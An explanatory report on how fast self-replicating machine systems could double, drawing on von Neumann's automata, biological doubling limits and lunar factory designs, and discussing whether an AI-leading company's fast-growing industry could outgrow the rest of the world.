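# Growth Rates and Resource Limits of Self-Replicating Machine Systems

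## What is a self-replicating machine system, and how is its growth measured?

A self-replicating machine system is a group of machines, often a whole factory or economy, that together can make all their own parts and assemble them. Because such a system can put its output into more of itself, it can double in size repeatedly. Engineers first took the idea seriously for space, where a small shipment of machines might grow into an industry without further launches. Researchers who study advanced AI have since taken it up because, if automated factories could double fast enough, their owner might end up with more productive machinery than everyone else combined. Physics and engineering determine how fast such factories could double and what would stop them, and work on these questions goes back to a thought experiment of the 1940s.

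### Von Neumann's design

Organisms produce offspring as complicated as themselves, but a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes. More generally, a machine that builds another must contain a description of it as well as the apparatus for carrying the description out, so each generation of machines ought to be simpler than its parent. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to resolve this paradox, and *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1951), the text of his September 1948 lecture, outlines a machine that can build another as complicated as itself. He gave a fuller account in lectures in December 1949, which the logician Arthur Burks later edited as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

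The machine floats in a reservoir that holds a practically unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of elementary part. These include girders, "muscles" that contract, organs that weld parts together or cut them apart, and simple switching elements that handle signals. The machine bumps into loose parts, tests what kind they are and keeps the ones it needs. This is the kinematic model, so called because the machine moves solid parts about. It has four components:

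- a constructor, A, which builds any machine whose description it receives;
- a copier, B, which duplicates any description;
- a controller, C, which switches A and B on in turn and finally cuts the product loose;
- a stored description of A, B and C, in the form of a chain of girders on which a side piece stands for 1 and a bare joint for 0.

In the 1949 version, the controller C first has B turn the description into two copies. A then uses up one copy as it builds a new A, B and C from the floating parts. C ties the other copy to the new machine and releases the pair. This leaves the parent without a description, so it cannot reproduce again. Burks pointed out in an editorial note that B has to make three copies for the process to turn one machine that can reproduce into two.

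The constructor follows the description as a set of instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. If the machine only followed the description, its offspring would have none and could not reproduce. Copying the description also avoids the infinite regress that would arise if it had to contain a description of itself, which would in turn need to be described. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, regard this double use of the description as the key to escaping the paradox of self-reference.

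Von Neumann argued that a machine should copy itself from a description, which doesn't change while it is being read, rather than by inspecting itself. To learn the state of a part in a working machine, the copier has to prod it, and this may set off other parts and change them before the copier reaches them.

Living cells turned out to work in much the same way. Ribosomes build proteins by following genetic instructions, while the enzyme DNA polymerase copies the DNA without interpreting it. This separation was not obvious in the 1940s. In a passage quoted in the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, the biologist Sydney Brenner observed that the physicist Erwin Schrödinger had taken chromosomes to be both the plan and the builder.

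Von Neumann established a point of logic. He set fuel and energy aside and assumed a supply of ready-made parts. He acknowledged that assuming the parts threw out half of the problem, and that "it may be the more important half". It surely is for the speed of replication, since making the parts takes nearly all the time and energy.

### Why the replicator is usually a factory

A replicator is anything, living or built, that produces working copies of itself from its surroundings, and how fast it can do this depends heavily on what those surroundings contain. The team at NASA's 1980 summer study on space automation imagined a robot that only has to insert a fuse into a second, otherwise complete robot (*Theoretical Background*, in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, ed. Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982). This robot "reproduces" very quickly, but its speed is not a useful measure of its ability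 to replicate, because someone else has already built nearly all of the copy.

Without ready-made parts, a single robot is not enough. The system must mine and smelt ore, draw wire, cut gears, make electronics, and build the machines that do all this. The self-replicating unit is therefore usually a factory or an economy. Today's industrial economy is an example if we count the people in it, because its machines and human workers together produce every kind of machine it contains. *Feasibility*, the engineering part of the same NASA study, accordingly allows that machine economies with human crews can also self-replicate.

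The NASA team called the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy unknown. Von Neumann had guessed that the simplest machine able to reproduce without loss would need millions of elementary parts, but he said he had no good estimate. The minimum size matters because it determines the seed, the first set of machines, from which all later growth starts. The team chose a 100-tonne seed for its lunar factory, partly because NASA could foresee landing that much on the Moon.

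### Closure and imported parts

Closure is the share of a system's parts, materials, energy and control that the system can supply itself. A system has parts closure if it can make every component it contains, and materials closure if it can extract every element and prepare every alloy and process chemical it needs from its surroundings. It has energy closure if it can build and run its own power supply, and control closure if it can direct the work without outside operators or computers. A fully closed system still takes in sunlight and ore and gives off waste heat.

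Every machine added to a system to make a missing part has parts of its own, so closing the system could require an endless list of new parts. The NASA team gave a simple test for whether the list ends. It converges if each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part, and it never ends if each requires more than one. When the average is 0.5, the final list is twice as long as the original, and at 0.9 it is ten times as long. Designers can lower the average by using the same few standard parts throughout the system.

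Most designs stop short of full closure and rely on some imported parts, which the system cannot make itself. For example, a small machine shop with a foundry and a lathe can cast and turn most of a second lathe, but it buys the ball bearings for the spindle. Hobbyists in the RepRap project, who build 3D printers that print many of the parts for further printers, call such parts "vitamins". Several studies that the NASA team reviewed estimated that manufacturing in space could reach 90 to 96 per cent closure, with the rest made up of items such as microchips, bearings and precision instruments.

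Importing a few per cent of a system's mass matters little at first, but the tonnage needed grows with the system. A 100-tonne system with 96 per cent closure needs 4 tonnes of imports to double. At 100,000 tonnes it needs 4,000 tonnes for the next doubling, so the outside supplier has to keep doubling its deliveries. If the supplier can send only 4 tonnes a year, the system adds 100 tonnes a year, and its growth is linear rather than exponential.

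Control can be easier to import than parts. Freitas and Merkle describe a "broadcast architecture" in which an outside source sends step-by-step instructions to many simple machines at once. The same signal works for ten machines or ten million. That advantage disappears if each machine needs its own human operator, because the system must then import more operators as it grows.

### The arithmetic of doubling

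Suppose that a system's growth at each moment is proportional to its size. Its size N at time t is then

N(t) = N₀ e^(λt)

where N₀ is the size of the seed and λ is the growth rate, the fraction by which the system grows per unit of time under continuous growth. The doubling time follows when we set N equal to 2N₀:

doubling time = ln 2 / λ ≈ 0.693 / λ

A system that doubles every year has λ = 0.693 per year. For comparison, Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) puts the doubling time of national economies in recent history at roughly 30 years, or λ of about 0.023 per year.

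A 100-tonne seed that doubles in mass every year would grow by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, in 10 years, reaching 102,400 tonnes, about the weight of a large aircraft carrier. After 20 years it would have grown by a factor of 1,048,576 to about 105 million tonnes, with half of that mass added in the final year.

No real system follows this curve for long. The simplest picture of a limit is the logistic equation,

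dN/dt = λN (1 − N/K)

in which K is the largest size that the surroundings can support. While N is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is practically exponential. At half of K the system grows at half its original proportional rate, and at K it stops. Give the 100-tonne seed a K of 100 million tonnes. In year 15 it weighs 3.2 million tonnes, only 3 per cent less than it would without any limit. In year 20 it weighs 51 million, less than half of the unlimited figure, and by year 25 it is nearly at its ceiling. Someone who measured the growth in year 15 would have had a hard time telling that the end was five or ten years away.

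Raising the ceiling K tenfold postpones the slowdown by only 3.3 doublings, here a little over three years. The logistic curve also slows growth more gradually than many actual limits do. A system that runs out of one essential material may stop much more abruptly.

### Copying time, doubling time and redirected industry

A system's doubling time can be much shorter or much longer than the time a machine needs to make one copy of itself. In each row below, 100 tonnes of machinery can make 100 tonnes of the same machinery in a year.

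| What happens to the output | Doubling time | Mass after 10 years | Mass after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy starts work when complete, and nothing fails | 1 year | 102,400 tonnes | 105 million tonnes |
| As above, but a fifth of all units fail at each year's end | 1.47 years | 11,000 tonnes | 1.2 million tonnes |
| Every new tonne starts work at once, and nothing fails | 0.69 years | 2.2 million tonnes | 49 billion tonnes |

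If 100 units become 200 by the end of the year but breakdowns leave only 160, the yearly growth factor falls from 2 to 1.6. Over 20 years, this cuts the final mass by a factor of nearly 90. If half of all units failed each year, the system would never grow. Output that leaves the system as useful products has a similar effect, so the NASA team thought a lunar factory should probably grow first and switch to production once it was big enough.

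The last row shows the gain from putting new equipment to work before the whole copy is finished. The NASA team called a closely related case "fast exponential" growth, in which all existing units help build the next one, so each further copy takes less time as the number of units rises. The best-known figure in *Feasibility*, an output of about a million tonnes a year after ten years, assumes this kind of growth. In the team's table, plain doubling gives only 51,200 tonnes a year at that point, half of what doubling every year from the start would give, because the first year is spent on setup. With the same seed and the same copying time of one year, the growth assumption alone changes the output by a factor of 24. In the table, each working year also takes two calendar years, presumably because solar-powered machines stand idle through the lunar night, so the ten years are twenty calendar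 years.

Redirecting existing industry can also double output, and in the statistics this looks the same as growth. If 5 per cent of a country's metalworking plants make trucks and the government raises that share to half, truck production rises tenfold, or more than three doublings, perhaps within a couple of years and without one new machine tool. Once every plant makes trucks, output is 20 times its starting level, and any further increase has to come from new plants. Such doublings measure how fast managers can retool, but they do not show how fast the machinery could reproduce itself.

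### What a short doubling time could do

A lead becomes a decisive advantage when it is large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals together. Exponential growth does not produce one by itself. Forethought makes the point with national economies: if two countries grow at the same exponential rate, the larger stays larger by exactly the same ratio, however fast both are growing. What counts is the difference between the rates. An actor that starts at 1/R of its rivals' combined size, and grows at λ₁ while they grow at λ₂, draws level after

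t = ln R / (λ₁ − λ₂)

Forethought considers an extreme case in which a single company that leads the world in AI acquires $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubles every month and everyone else's stays constant, it has $512 trillion after nine months. Forethought thought this unlikely. It estimated that physical capital would double in about a year just after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do essentially all human cognitive work), though in a later note on the same page it called faster doubling more plausible than it had first seemed. With yearly doubling, the company needs almost nine years to catch up if everyone else's capital stays constant, and about seventeen if its rivals copy enough of the technology to double theirs every two years.

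Fast growth is also not enough if resource limits stop it too early. The company in this example has to grow more than 400-fold to own more than the rest of the world. If it doubles every month but runs short of electricity or copper after six doublings, it stops at $64 trillion, about a sixth of what everyone else owns.

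## How fast do living things double, and what stops them going faster?

A factory system that doubled every year would be slow compared with living things. The fastest-growing known organism, the salt-marsh bacterium *Vibrio natriegens*, doubles in a little under ten minutes. Organisms replicate without human help, and biologists have measured the growth of hundreds of species, so they are a natural source of evidence on how short a doubling time can be.

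### Measured doubling times

| Organism | Conditions | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens* | Brain-heart broth with sea salt, 37 °C | 9.8 minutes |
| *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium | Rich broth, 37 °C | 20 minutes |
| *Synechococcus elongatus* UTEX 2973, a photosynthetic bacterium | Bright light, 3 per cent carbon dioxide, 41 °C | 1.9 hours |
| Baker's yeast | Sugar | About 2 hours |
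| Diatom, a single-celled alga | Light, 20 °C | About 9 hours |
| Fruit fly | Ample food, 29 °C | 1.2 days if every egg survives |
| Duckweed, a small floating plant | Light, 20 °C | About 2.3 days |
| Rat | Good conditions | About 6 weeks |

The *V. natriegens* figure comes from *Chasing bacterial chassis for metabolic engineering*, which also gives 15 minutes for the same broth with a different mix of added salts. Cultures have beaten ten minutes only on rich broths of this kind and only for short periods, according to *Unraveling the impact of pH, sodium concentration, and medium osmolality*. The *E. coli* figure is from Mehta and Kondev (2025), in *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?*

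UTEX 2973 is a cyanobacterium, a bacterium that gets its energy from light. *Synechococcus elongatus UTEX 2973, a fast growing cyanobacterial chassis for biosynthesis* reports the 1.9-hour doubling time and compares it to the growth of yeast. The carbon dioxide in that experiment was about 70 times as concentrated as in ordinary air. *Genomic analysis and biochemical profiling of an unaxenic strain of Synechococcus sp* cites a doubling time of 1.5 hours for the same strain.

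The diatom and duckweed rows give typical values, not records. They come from curves in *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* (Lynch, Trickovic and Kempes, 2022), which were fitted to data adjusted to 20 °C. The values are for a diatom with a dry mass of 100 picograms and a duckweed plant of 0.1 milligrams.

The animal figures come from Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast automated factories might multiply. Its rat figure comes from a school biology textbook, and its fruit fly figure comes from a calculation based on the life cycle. An egg becomes an adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so two flies could become 202 in eight days. If only one egg in ten survives, the same calculation gives a doubling time of about three days.

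### How fast can a ribosome copy itself?

A growing cell spends most of its effort on making protein, and the machine that does this is the ribosome. Ribosomes themselves consist partly of protein, so a cell cannot double until its ribosomes have made the protein for as many new ones. In *E. coli* each ribosome contains about 7,400 amino acids, the building blocks of protein, and it can join at most about 20 of them per second. Copying its own protein therefore takes

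7,400 / 20 = 370 seconds,

or about six minutes. *Costs of ribosomal RNA stabilization affect ribosome composition at maximum growth rate* gets the same result and adds that even *E. coli* strains optimised for growth remain far from this limit.

The 370 seconds are the ribosome's payback time, the time a piece of equipment takes to produce as much as went into making it. For a lone ribosome, this is also the doubling time. A cell has thousands of ribosomes that share the work, and each new one starts working as soon as it is complete. As with machinery that goes into use at once, the doubling time is then 0.693 times the payback time, or just over four minutes.

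No cell can consist of ribosomes alone. Suppose that ribosomes make up a share φ of the cell's protein. To keep that share constant as the cell grows, they must devote the same share of their work to making more ribosomes. *Emergence of robust growth laws from optimal regulation of ribosome synthesis* gives the example of a cell with 30 per cent of its protein in ribosomes, in which 30 per cent of the ribosomes are busy making ribosomes. The growth rate per second is then

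λ = φ × 20 / 7,400

and at 30 per cent the doubling time is about 14 minutes. To double in 20 minutes, *E. coli* needs about 21 per cent of its protein in ribosomes, provided that they all work at full speed. *V. natriegens* would need about 44 per cent if its ribosomes are no faster. It does seem to invest heavily in them: *Is faster always better?* counts at least 13 copies of the gene cluster for ribosomal RNA, against seven in *E. coli*.

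*A Coarse-Grained Biophysical Model of E. coli* predicts that beyond a certain number, ribosomes and their supporting proteins crowd the cell so much that molecules take longer to meet, and growth slows. Cells also use protein for things other than growth. When *E. coli* is short of food, it makes more of the parts for its flagella, the filaments it swims with, and more transporters for nutrients that aren't there. *From coarse to fine* presents this as strong evidence against the view that *E. coli* allocates its protein purely to maximise growth. In the wild, the benefit of being ready for new food presumably outweighs some loss of growth rate.

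### What the rest of the cell adds

An *E. coli* ribosome contains twice as much RNA as protein by mass. RNA polymerase makes this RNA, and ribosomes make the polymerase, so RNA production sets its own limit on growth. A ribosome with more protein and less RNA would need less polymerase but take longer to make its own protein. According to earlier work described in *Growth-laws and invariants from ribosome biogenesis in lower Eukarya* (2020), the actual proportions in *E. coli* allow the fastest growth.

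Abner, Šverns and colleagues (2023), in *Self-reproduction and doubling time limits of different cellular subsystems*, calculated how much each further part of the cell adds to the doubling time. They started with a model "cell" of ribosomal protein alone and added components step by step. Their models count the full time a ribosome takes to make its own protein, so they start from six minutes rather than four.

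| What the model cell has to copy | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Ribosomal protein only | 362 seconds (6 minutes) |
| Also the enzymes that make amino acids | 962 seconds (16 minutes) |
| Also RNA and the machinery that makes it | 1,127 seconds (19 minutes) |
| Also the membrane, its proteins and energy supply | 2,463 seconds (41 minutes) |
| A basic cell with DNA, making its own building blocks | 2,474 seconds (41 minutes) |
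| A basic cell with DNA, taking its building blocks from a rich broth | 936 seconds (16 minutes) |

The second row shows how the delays add up. Like the ribosome, every enzyme needs time to process as many amino acids as it contains, about three seconds in the model. Each amino acid has to pass through a chain of 200 reactions, each with its own enzyme, so the chain adds 200 × 3 = 600 seconds to the ribosome's 362.

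The doubling time therefore depends on how many kinds of machinery the cell must copy and on their payback times. In the simpler models the amount of machinery doesn't matter, so a cell with 10,000 ribosomes doubles as fast as a cell with one. The cell doubles faster in the rich broth in the last row because it imports its building blocks and doesn't need enzymes to make them, but this reduces its closure.

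Adding the membrane introduces a different kind of limit, the cell's surface area. Food has to enter through the surface, and in these models the energy machinery sits there too. In the fastest-growing complete model cells, membrane proteins cover the entire surface, leaving no room for more.

These limits apply to a simplified cell with parts like those of *E. coli*. *V. natriegens* in a rich broth doubles in well under the model's 16 minutes.

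Mehta and Kondev tried to derive a more general limit from the constants of physics. They estimated how often molecules in water can meet, and what fraction of those meetings have enough energy to overcome the reaction's energy barrier. With a barrier of 0.5 electronvolts, a ribosome-sized replicator would need at least 480 seconds to double, close to the record of *V. natriegens*. The limit drops to 10 seconds with a barrier of 0.4 electronvolts, and rises to about 3,000 years with a barrier of 1 electronvolt. Because the estimate is so sensitive to the barrier, it cannot rule out a replicator dozens of times faster than any bacterium, if someone could design better catalysts.

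### Overlapping rounds of copying

*E. coli* needs about 40 minutes to copy its DNA but can divide every 20 minutes. It can do this because it starts the next round of copying before the current one has finished, as *Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States* explains.

Copying begins at one point on the circular chromosome and proceeds in both directions. Each round takes 40 minutes, but a fast-growing cell starts a new round at the same point every 20 minutes, before the previous round has finished copying the chromosome. A round therefore finishes every 20 minutes, in time for each division. The daughter cells inherit chromosomes that are already partly copied for their own daughters.

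Ribosome production overlaps in a similar way. *Ribosome self-assembly leads to overlapping reproduction cycles and increases growth rate* (2018) estimates that, at a doubling time of 21 minutes, the parts of a new ribosome take about six minutes to assemble. Existing ribosomes start making the next batch of ribosomal protein while the previous batch is still assembling.

A system can double in less time than its slowest job takes if several rounds of that job can run at once. DNA copying is especially well suited to this because a half-copied chromosome can already serve as a template for further copies. But a half-assembled ribosome, like a half-built factory, produces nothing, and the material in it is idle until it is complete.

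### Do larger organisms double more slowly?

Larger organisms generally double more slowly. Studies have found that maximum growth rates fall roughly as body mass to the power of −1/4 or −1/3. With an exponent of −1/4, an animal 10,000 times as heavy as another takes ten times as long to double.

There are two main physical explanations for why larger organisms grow more slowly. The first is that food enters an organism through its surfaces, whose area increases with the square of its length, while the tissue that needs the food increases with the cube, so the supply per gram falls as mass to the power of −1/3. The second is that large animals distribute food through branching networks such as blood vessels, and models of these networks predict an exponent of −1/4.

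Lynch and colleagues found a weaker relationship than either explanation predicts. They collected data on 934 kinds of organism and used the fastest growth in body mass at any stage of life, which for animals differs from population growth. The exponent was about −0.2 for animals and for single-celled organisms with a nucleus that feed on organic matter, and even closer to zero for organisms that live on light. Among bacteria that feed on organic matter, larger species instead grow faster, possibly because parts such as the cell wall and DNA take up a larger share of a very small cell and leave less room for ribosomes.

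An individual species' size is a poor guide to how fast it doubles. *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* is about as big as *E. coli*, but it takes 24 hours to double under the best conditions, according to Asimov Press' *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division*.

Lynch and colleagues propose that large organisms grow more slowly because harmful mutations build up in their populations. Natural selection can remove a slightly harmful mutation only if its effect is large enough to outweigh chance, and chance matters more in small populations. Larger organisms tend to have smaller populations, so they accumulate more mutations that slow growth a little. This hypothesis does not rule out physical constraints as well. If it is right, some of the slowness of large animals is an accident of evolution that engineers would not have to reproduce.

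That matters for machines because Forethought expects engineers to build ever smaller replicators to speed up growth. At an exponent of −0.2, making a replicator a million times lighter would shorten its doubling time by a factor of only 16.

### Why growing on light takes longer

In the data of Lynch and colleagues, cyanobacteria grow nearly ten times more slowly on average than bacteria that feed on organic matter. This is mainly because they must use a lot of their protein to capture light and turn carbon dioxide into sugar. A cell has room for only so much protein, as *Systems and Photosystems* argues, so this leaves less for ribosomes. A bacterium in broth doesn't need these photosynthetic proteins, because other organisms have already made the organic matter it feeds on.

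Power also limits growth once there are many cells. Single-celled organisms produce roughly one gram of dry mass for every 10,000 joules they use, according to Mehta and Kondev. At that rate, a kilogram of dry bacterial mass that doubles every 20 minutes consumes about 6 kilowatts, much of which ends up as heat. Full sunlight delivers about 1 kilowatt per square metre, and photosynthesis captures only a few per cent of it, so the same kilogram would have to spread over more than a hundred square metres to grow this fast on sunlight. A thin culture can get enough light, but once the cells shade one another, growth depends on the lit area and is no longer exponential.

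### Can biology tell us how fast machines could double?

Forethought uses the animal figures to estimate how fast automated industry could double at the limits of technology. It sets bacteria aside because they may be too simple to build complex machines. Fruit flies have brains and can double in days. Rats, which are stronger and more intelligent, need about six weeks. Forethought concludes that days or weeks is a reasonable upper bound on how fast robots could multiply.

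An organism's measured growth rate proves that its kind of replicator can grow that fast. It doesn't show that a factory could grow as fast or that nothing could grow faster, so "upper bound" is the wrong term for it.

Forethought also used a second method, extrapolating from the way costs fall as production grows. It assumed that robots could increase from fewer than 100,000 to 10¹⁴, about as many as 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power. If the doubling time started at one year, it would fall by that point to a few days on conservative assumptions, a few hours on middle ones and less than a second on the most aggressive ones. Because the method allows doubling times that short, it is not much of a guide to physical limits.

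Duckweed and cyanobacteria live on light, carbon dioxide, water and dissolved minerals and still double in days or hours, so fast doubling does not require food made by other organisms. Flies and rats are a weaker comparison for machines because they do eat such food. Rats cannot make about half of the amino acids in their protein, and they also need vitamins from their diet. If they had to produce their own grain, the rats and the grain together could double no faster than the grain supply.

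The materials are a bigger problem. Organisms consist mostly of a few light elements, which enzymes put together in water at mild temperatures. An industrial economy also needs steel, copper, aluminium and pure silicon. No organism smelts metal or sends electric power through copper cables, so the growth of flies and rats is no guide to how long these steps take. A self-replicating factory system has to copy its smelters and power stations, which take far longer to make up for what went into building them than the three seconds an enzyme needs.

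Animals are also hard to direct. Forethought concedes in a footnote that people cannot program a fruit fly's brain as they can a computer chip. It suggests that future replicators might instead have instincts that make them stop multiplying at some point and start building more complex machines. The replicators could then multiply as fast as insects, but mines and smelters would still limit how fast they could build metal machinery.

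The strongest support for the biological argument is that living things already show that complex structures can replicate within hours or days. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of If Anyone Builds It's online companion to a book on the dangers of AI, describes algae as microscopic solar-powered factories that copy themselves. Their ribosomes can build an enormous range of proteins, depending on the instructions they receive. This leaves open whether protein-like machinery could do the work that industry now does with metals, or could build and run metal machinery much faster than people do.

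Designs for artificial replicators are still much slower than living things. Freitas and Merkle compared living replicators with several artificial ones, including their own theoretical molecular assembler, a tiny machine that would build things molecule by molecule. The assembler would have to replicate at least 1,000 times faster to match living things, but as designed it would still be at least ten times faster than conventional industrial machinery.

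## What self-replicating machines have been designed or built?

Nobody has yet built a machine system that can copy itself from raw materials. Engineers have designed several on paper and built a few devices that make or assemble part of themselves. The main designs have copying times of five weeks to two years, but in the three lunar designs the time is a starting assumption, not a calculated result.

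| Paper design | Starting mass | Copying time | What people would supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's lunar factory, 1980 | 100 tonnes | 1 working year, assumed | The seed, and perhaps 4 to 10 per cent of later mass |
| Lackner and Wendt's auxons, 1995 | About 20 kg per robot | 3 to 6 months | The first colony and occasional reprogramming |
| Metzger's lunar industry, 2016 | 7.7 tonnes in the first set | 2 years per generation, assumed | Electronics and remote operators, less with each generation |
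| Ellery's lunar constructor, 2017 | Not specified | 6 months per generation, assumed | The first machine |
| Autofac | 50 kg | 5 weeks | Steel, electronics, electricity, computing and advice |

### NASA's lunar factory

In June 1979 a NASA workshop considered how to make a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon, enough for power satellites with a capacity of 500 gigawatts. The plan started with 100 tonnes of machinery and an investment of about $1 billion. According to Freitas and Merkle, a plant that made only solar cells would need 6,000 years, while one that could also copy itself would need less than 20. The first plant's output works out to about 170 tonnes of cells a year. If the plant instead doubled in size every year for 13 years, for example, and made no cells in that time, it would be 8,192 times as large and could then make the million tonnes in nine months.

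The leaders of NASA's ten-week summer study in 1980 decided to avoid full self-replication because it was controversial. But Robert Frosch, then the head of NASA, liked the idea, and he joined the discussions in person and insisted that someone look at it. Four participants formed a separate team to do so.

A chapter of the study edited by Freitas and Gilbreath describes two designs. In the first, a factory builds three complete copies of itself at neighbouring sites and then switches to making useful products, so there are 40 factories after three generations. The second is a single factory that grows outwards from a 100-tonne seed covering a disc 120 metres across.

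Mining robots dig up lunar soil around the edge of the disc and take it to a chemical plant, which extracts the elements with hydrofluoric acid. Other machines cast metal and basalt into parts and trim them with lasers. Robots then assemble the parts into new machinery and add it at the rim. Meanwhile the mining robots refill the inner edge of their pit with slag, and paving robots lay a floor over it so that the factory can expand.

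| Part of the seed | Job | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant | Turns soil into elements and process chemicals | 15.3–76.4 |
| Solar canopy | Roofs the whole factory with solar cells | 22 |
| Fabrication machines | Cast and machine the parts | 0.1–20.4 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil into basalt slabs with focused sunlight | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig, haul, level and refill | 4.4 |
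| Mobile robots | Install and repair machinery | 4 |
| Assembly robots, warehouse and vehicles | Put parts together, store and move them | 2.1–3.2 |
| Central computer | Directs the factory | 2.2 |
| Radio beacons | Tell the robots where they are | 1 |
| Total | | 63–146 |

The team first chose a copying time of one year as a trial figure, then estimated how much machinery it would take to make 100 tonnes of parts in a working year. The estimates ranged from 63 to 146 tonnes. Because 100 tonnes falls within that range, the team considered the design tentatively feasible. At that rate of production, the machinery would take between 0.6 and 1.5 working years to copy itself. Most of the uncertainty comes from the chemical plant. The power estimates vary even more, from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, and the lower mass total leaves out about 3 tonnes of equipment for making electronics.

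The copying time also excludes the first working year, which the robots spend paving the site and unpacking the seed. A smaller seed would have been hard to design because some of the equipment doesn't shrink well. The smallest practical acid plant weighs about a tonne, and the two in the seed weigh only 1.25 tonnes each. The team wanted the factory to run without people but accepted that workers on Earth could steer it by remote control.

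The team proposed to work up to such a factory through four demonstrations on Earth:

- In Phase A, a robot arm assembles a second arm from ready-made parts, copies its own program into it and switches it on. The second arm must then build a third, which the team called the Fertility Test.
- In Phase B, the arm also assembles useful products from a wider range of parts.
- In Phase C, the system receives only metal bars, ingots and sheets. It has to make every part itself, including the parts of the machines that make the parts.
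- In Phase D, it receives only soil and ore.

The team expected Phase C to be much harder than the first two and Phase D to be the hardest. Frosch left when a new president took office in 1981, and Freitas and Merkle report that NASA's new leadership chose not to fund the programme.

### Auxons in the desert

In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt published a plan for a colony of simple robots, or "auxons", that would use desert soil and air as raw materials and sunlight for power. They wanted to turn carbon dioxide from the air into rock, but the machinery would have cost far too much to buy, so they concluded that it would have to build itself.

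In Bass's *Robot, Build Thyself*, digger auxons scrape up an inch of soil, transport auxons carry it to electric ovens, production auxons shape the metals and silicon into machine parts and solar panels, and assembly auxons put these in place. The colony has no central computer, and each robot responds only to what is happening around it. According to Freitas and Merkle, the robots are 10 to 30 centimetres long, with about one for every 10 square metres, and draw their electricity from a grid of ceramic tracks.

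The ovens run at up to 2,300 °C and use silicon and carbon to pull the oxygen out of metal oxides. Aluminium smelters need much less heat because they add a fluoride, but fluorides are scarce in ordinary soil. Because the colony relies only on common elements, it doesn't have to dig up far more soil than it uses, which would take energy and slow its growth. However, hydrogen leaks easily at such high temperatures and can explode in air. Other researchers preferred acid processes, which run cooler and waste less energy.

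Lackner and Wendt expected the colony to double every three to six months. Bass gives six months and says that a colony the size of a football field could cover the continent in ten years. Bass's figures are inconsistent, because growing from a football field to the area of North America takes about 32 doublings, or 16 years at six months each. Covering it in ten years would require the colony to double in less than four months.

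The plan describes the chemistry of the ovens but, as Freitas and Merkle point out, doesn't discuss what the robots, furnaces, sensors or chip-making plant would consist of. Without a parts list, nobody can tell whether the colony could make all its own equipment, or how much the parts that are hardest to make would lengthen the doubling time. The two physicists' estimate of the development cost, between $1 billion and $100 billion, also reflects how much of the design was unsettled.

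### Later designs for the Moon

Most of the cost of a lunar factory would come from launching the seed, the initial set of machines. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) therefore starts with a seed too small to copy itself. It weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes eight 3D printers, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells and three humanoid robots that people on Earth operate.

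This first set builds a cruder second set, whose machines must be 2.5 times as heavy to do the same work because their alloys are poor. Later generations make better materials and a larger share of their own electronics, rising from 90 per cent in the third generation to 100 per cent in the sixth, when the industry no longer needs Earth. In the fastest version, 41 tonnes of launched equipment grow to 40,000 tonnes on the Moon. A slower version needs only 12 tonnes from Earth but ends with 156 tonnes.

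The weak point is the speed of the printers. The fast version assumes that each prints half a kilogram an hour, but commercial printers at the time printed only 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour. At that speed a generation could take ten years instead of two, and machines would break down in the meantime. Adding printers shortens the copying time only up to a point, because each added printer must be copied too. The copying time can't fall below the time a printer needs to print its own mass. Ribosomes set the same kind of limit for a cell.

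A 300-kilogram printer that prints 0.1 kilograms an hour for 70 per cent of the time would take about six months to print its own mass. Metzger and colleagues give three months, which fits their smaller 169-kilogram printer better. To speed this up, they suggest printing only the moulds and casting the parts from molten metal, which should reach one kilogram an hour. If limited sunlight lets the machines run for only 40 per cent of the time instead of 70, the industry ends up less than a tenth as large, because the lost output compounds over the generations.

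Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has concentrated on the components that would be hardest for a lunar replicator to make. In *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value* (2017), he argued that a machine able to print electric motors and electronics could make almost any robot, including itself. His group had built motors with printed cores of plastic and iron particles, and a flat motor with printed coils, but it still assembled them by hand and had not yet printed any electronics. He proposed using vacuum tubes instead of microchips because a lunar factory could make the tubes from nickel, tungsten, glass and a few other materials.

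Ellery expected a working prototype within six years and said that one complete replicator on the Moon could become about a million in another six. Each machine would have to make two copies every six months, tripling the population in that time and doubling it in less than four months. He assumed the six-month figure and did not derive it from a design.

Later work has kept to simple technology. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) builds on Ellery's lunar designs and proposes nuclear power from lunar materials, so that the machines could also work through the two-week night. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) gives up full autonomy. Its factory imports the most complicated machinery, and people would probably operate a lunar version remotely from Earth. Such a factory is much easier to build, but its imports and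 number of operators have to grow with it.

### Machines that copy part of themselves

RepRap is a desktop 3D printer that makes many of its own parts out of plastic. Adrian Bowyer and his colleagues at the University of Bath gave the design away so that anyone with a printer could make another for a friend. According to the project's website, the machine makes 70 per cent of its parts. *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, a thesis on the first version, estimated that a redesign could reach 67 per cent, and that new tool heads for resin, conductive alloy and flexible plastic could raise this to 94 per cent. Motors, cables, the heating element and some of the electronics would still come from outside. These percentages overstate the printer's self-sufficiency because a plastic bracket counts as much as a motor.

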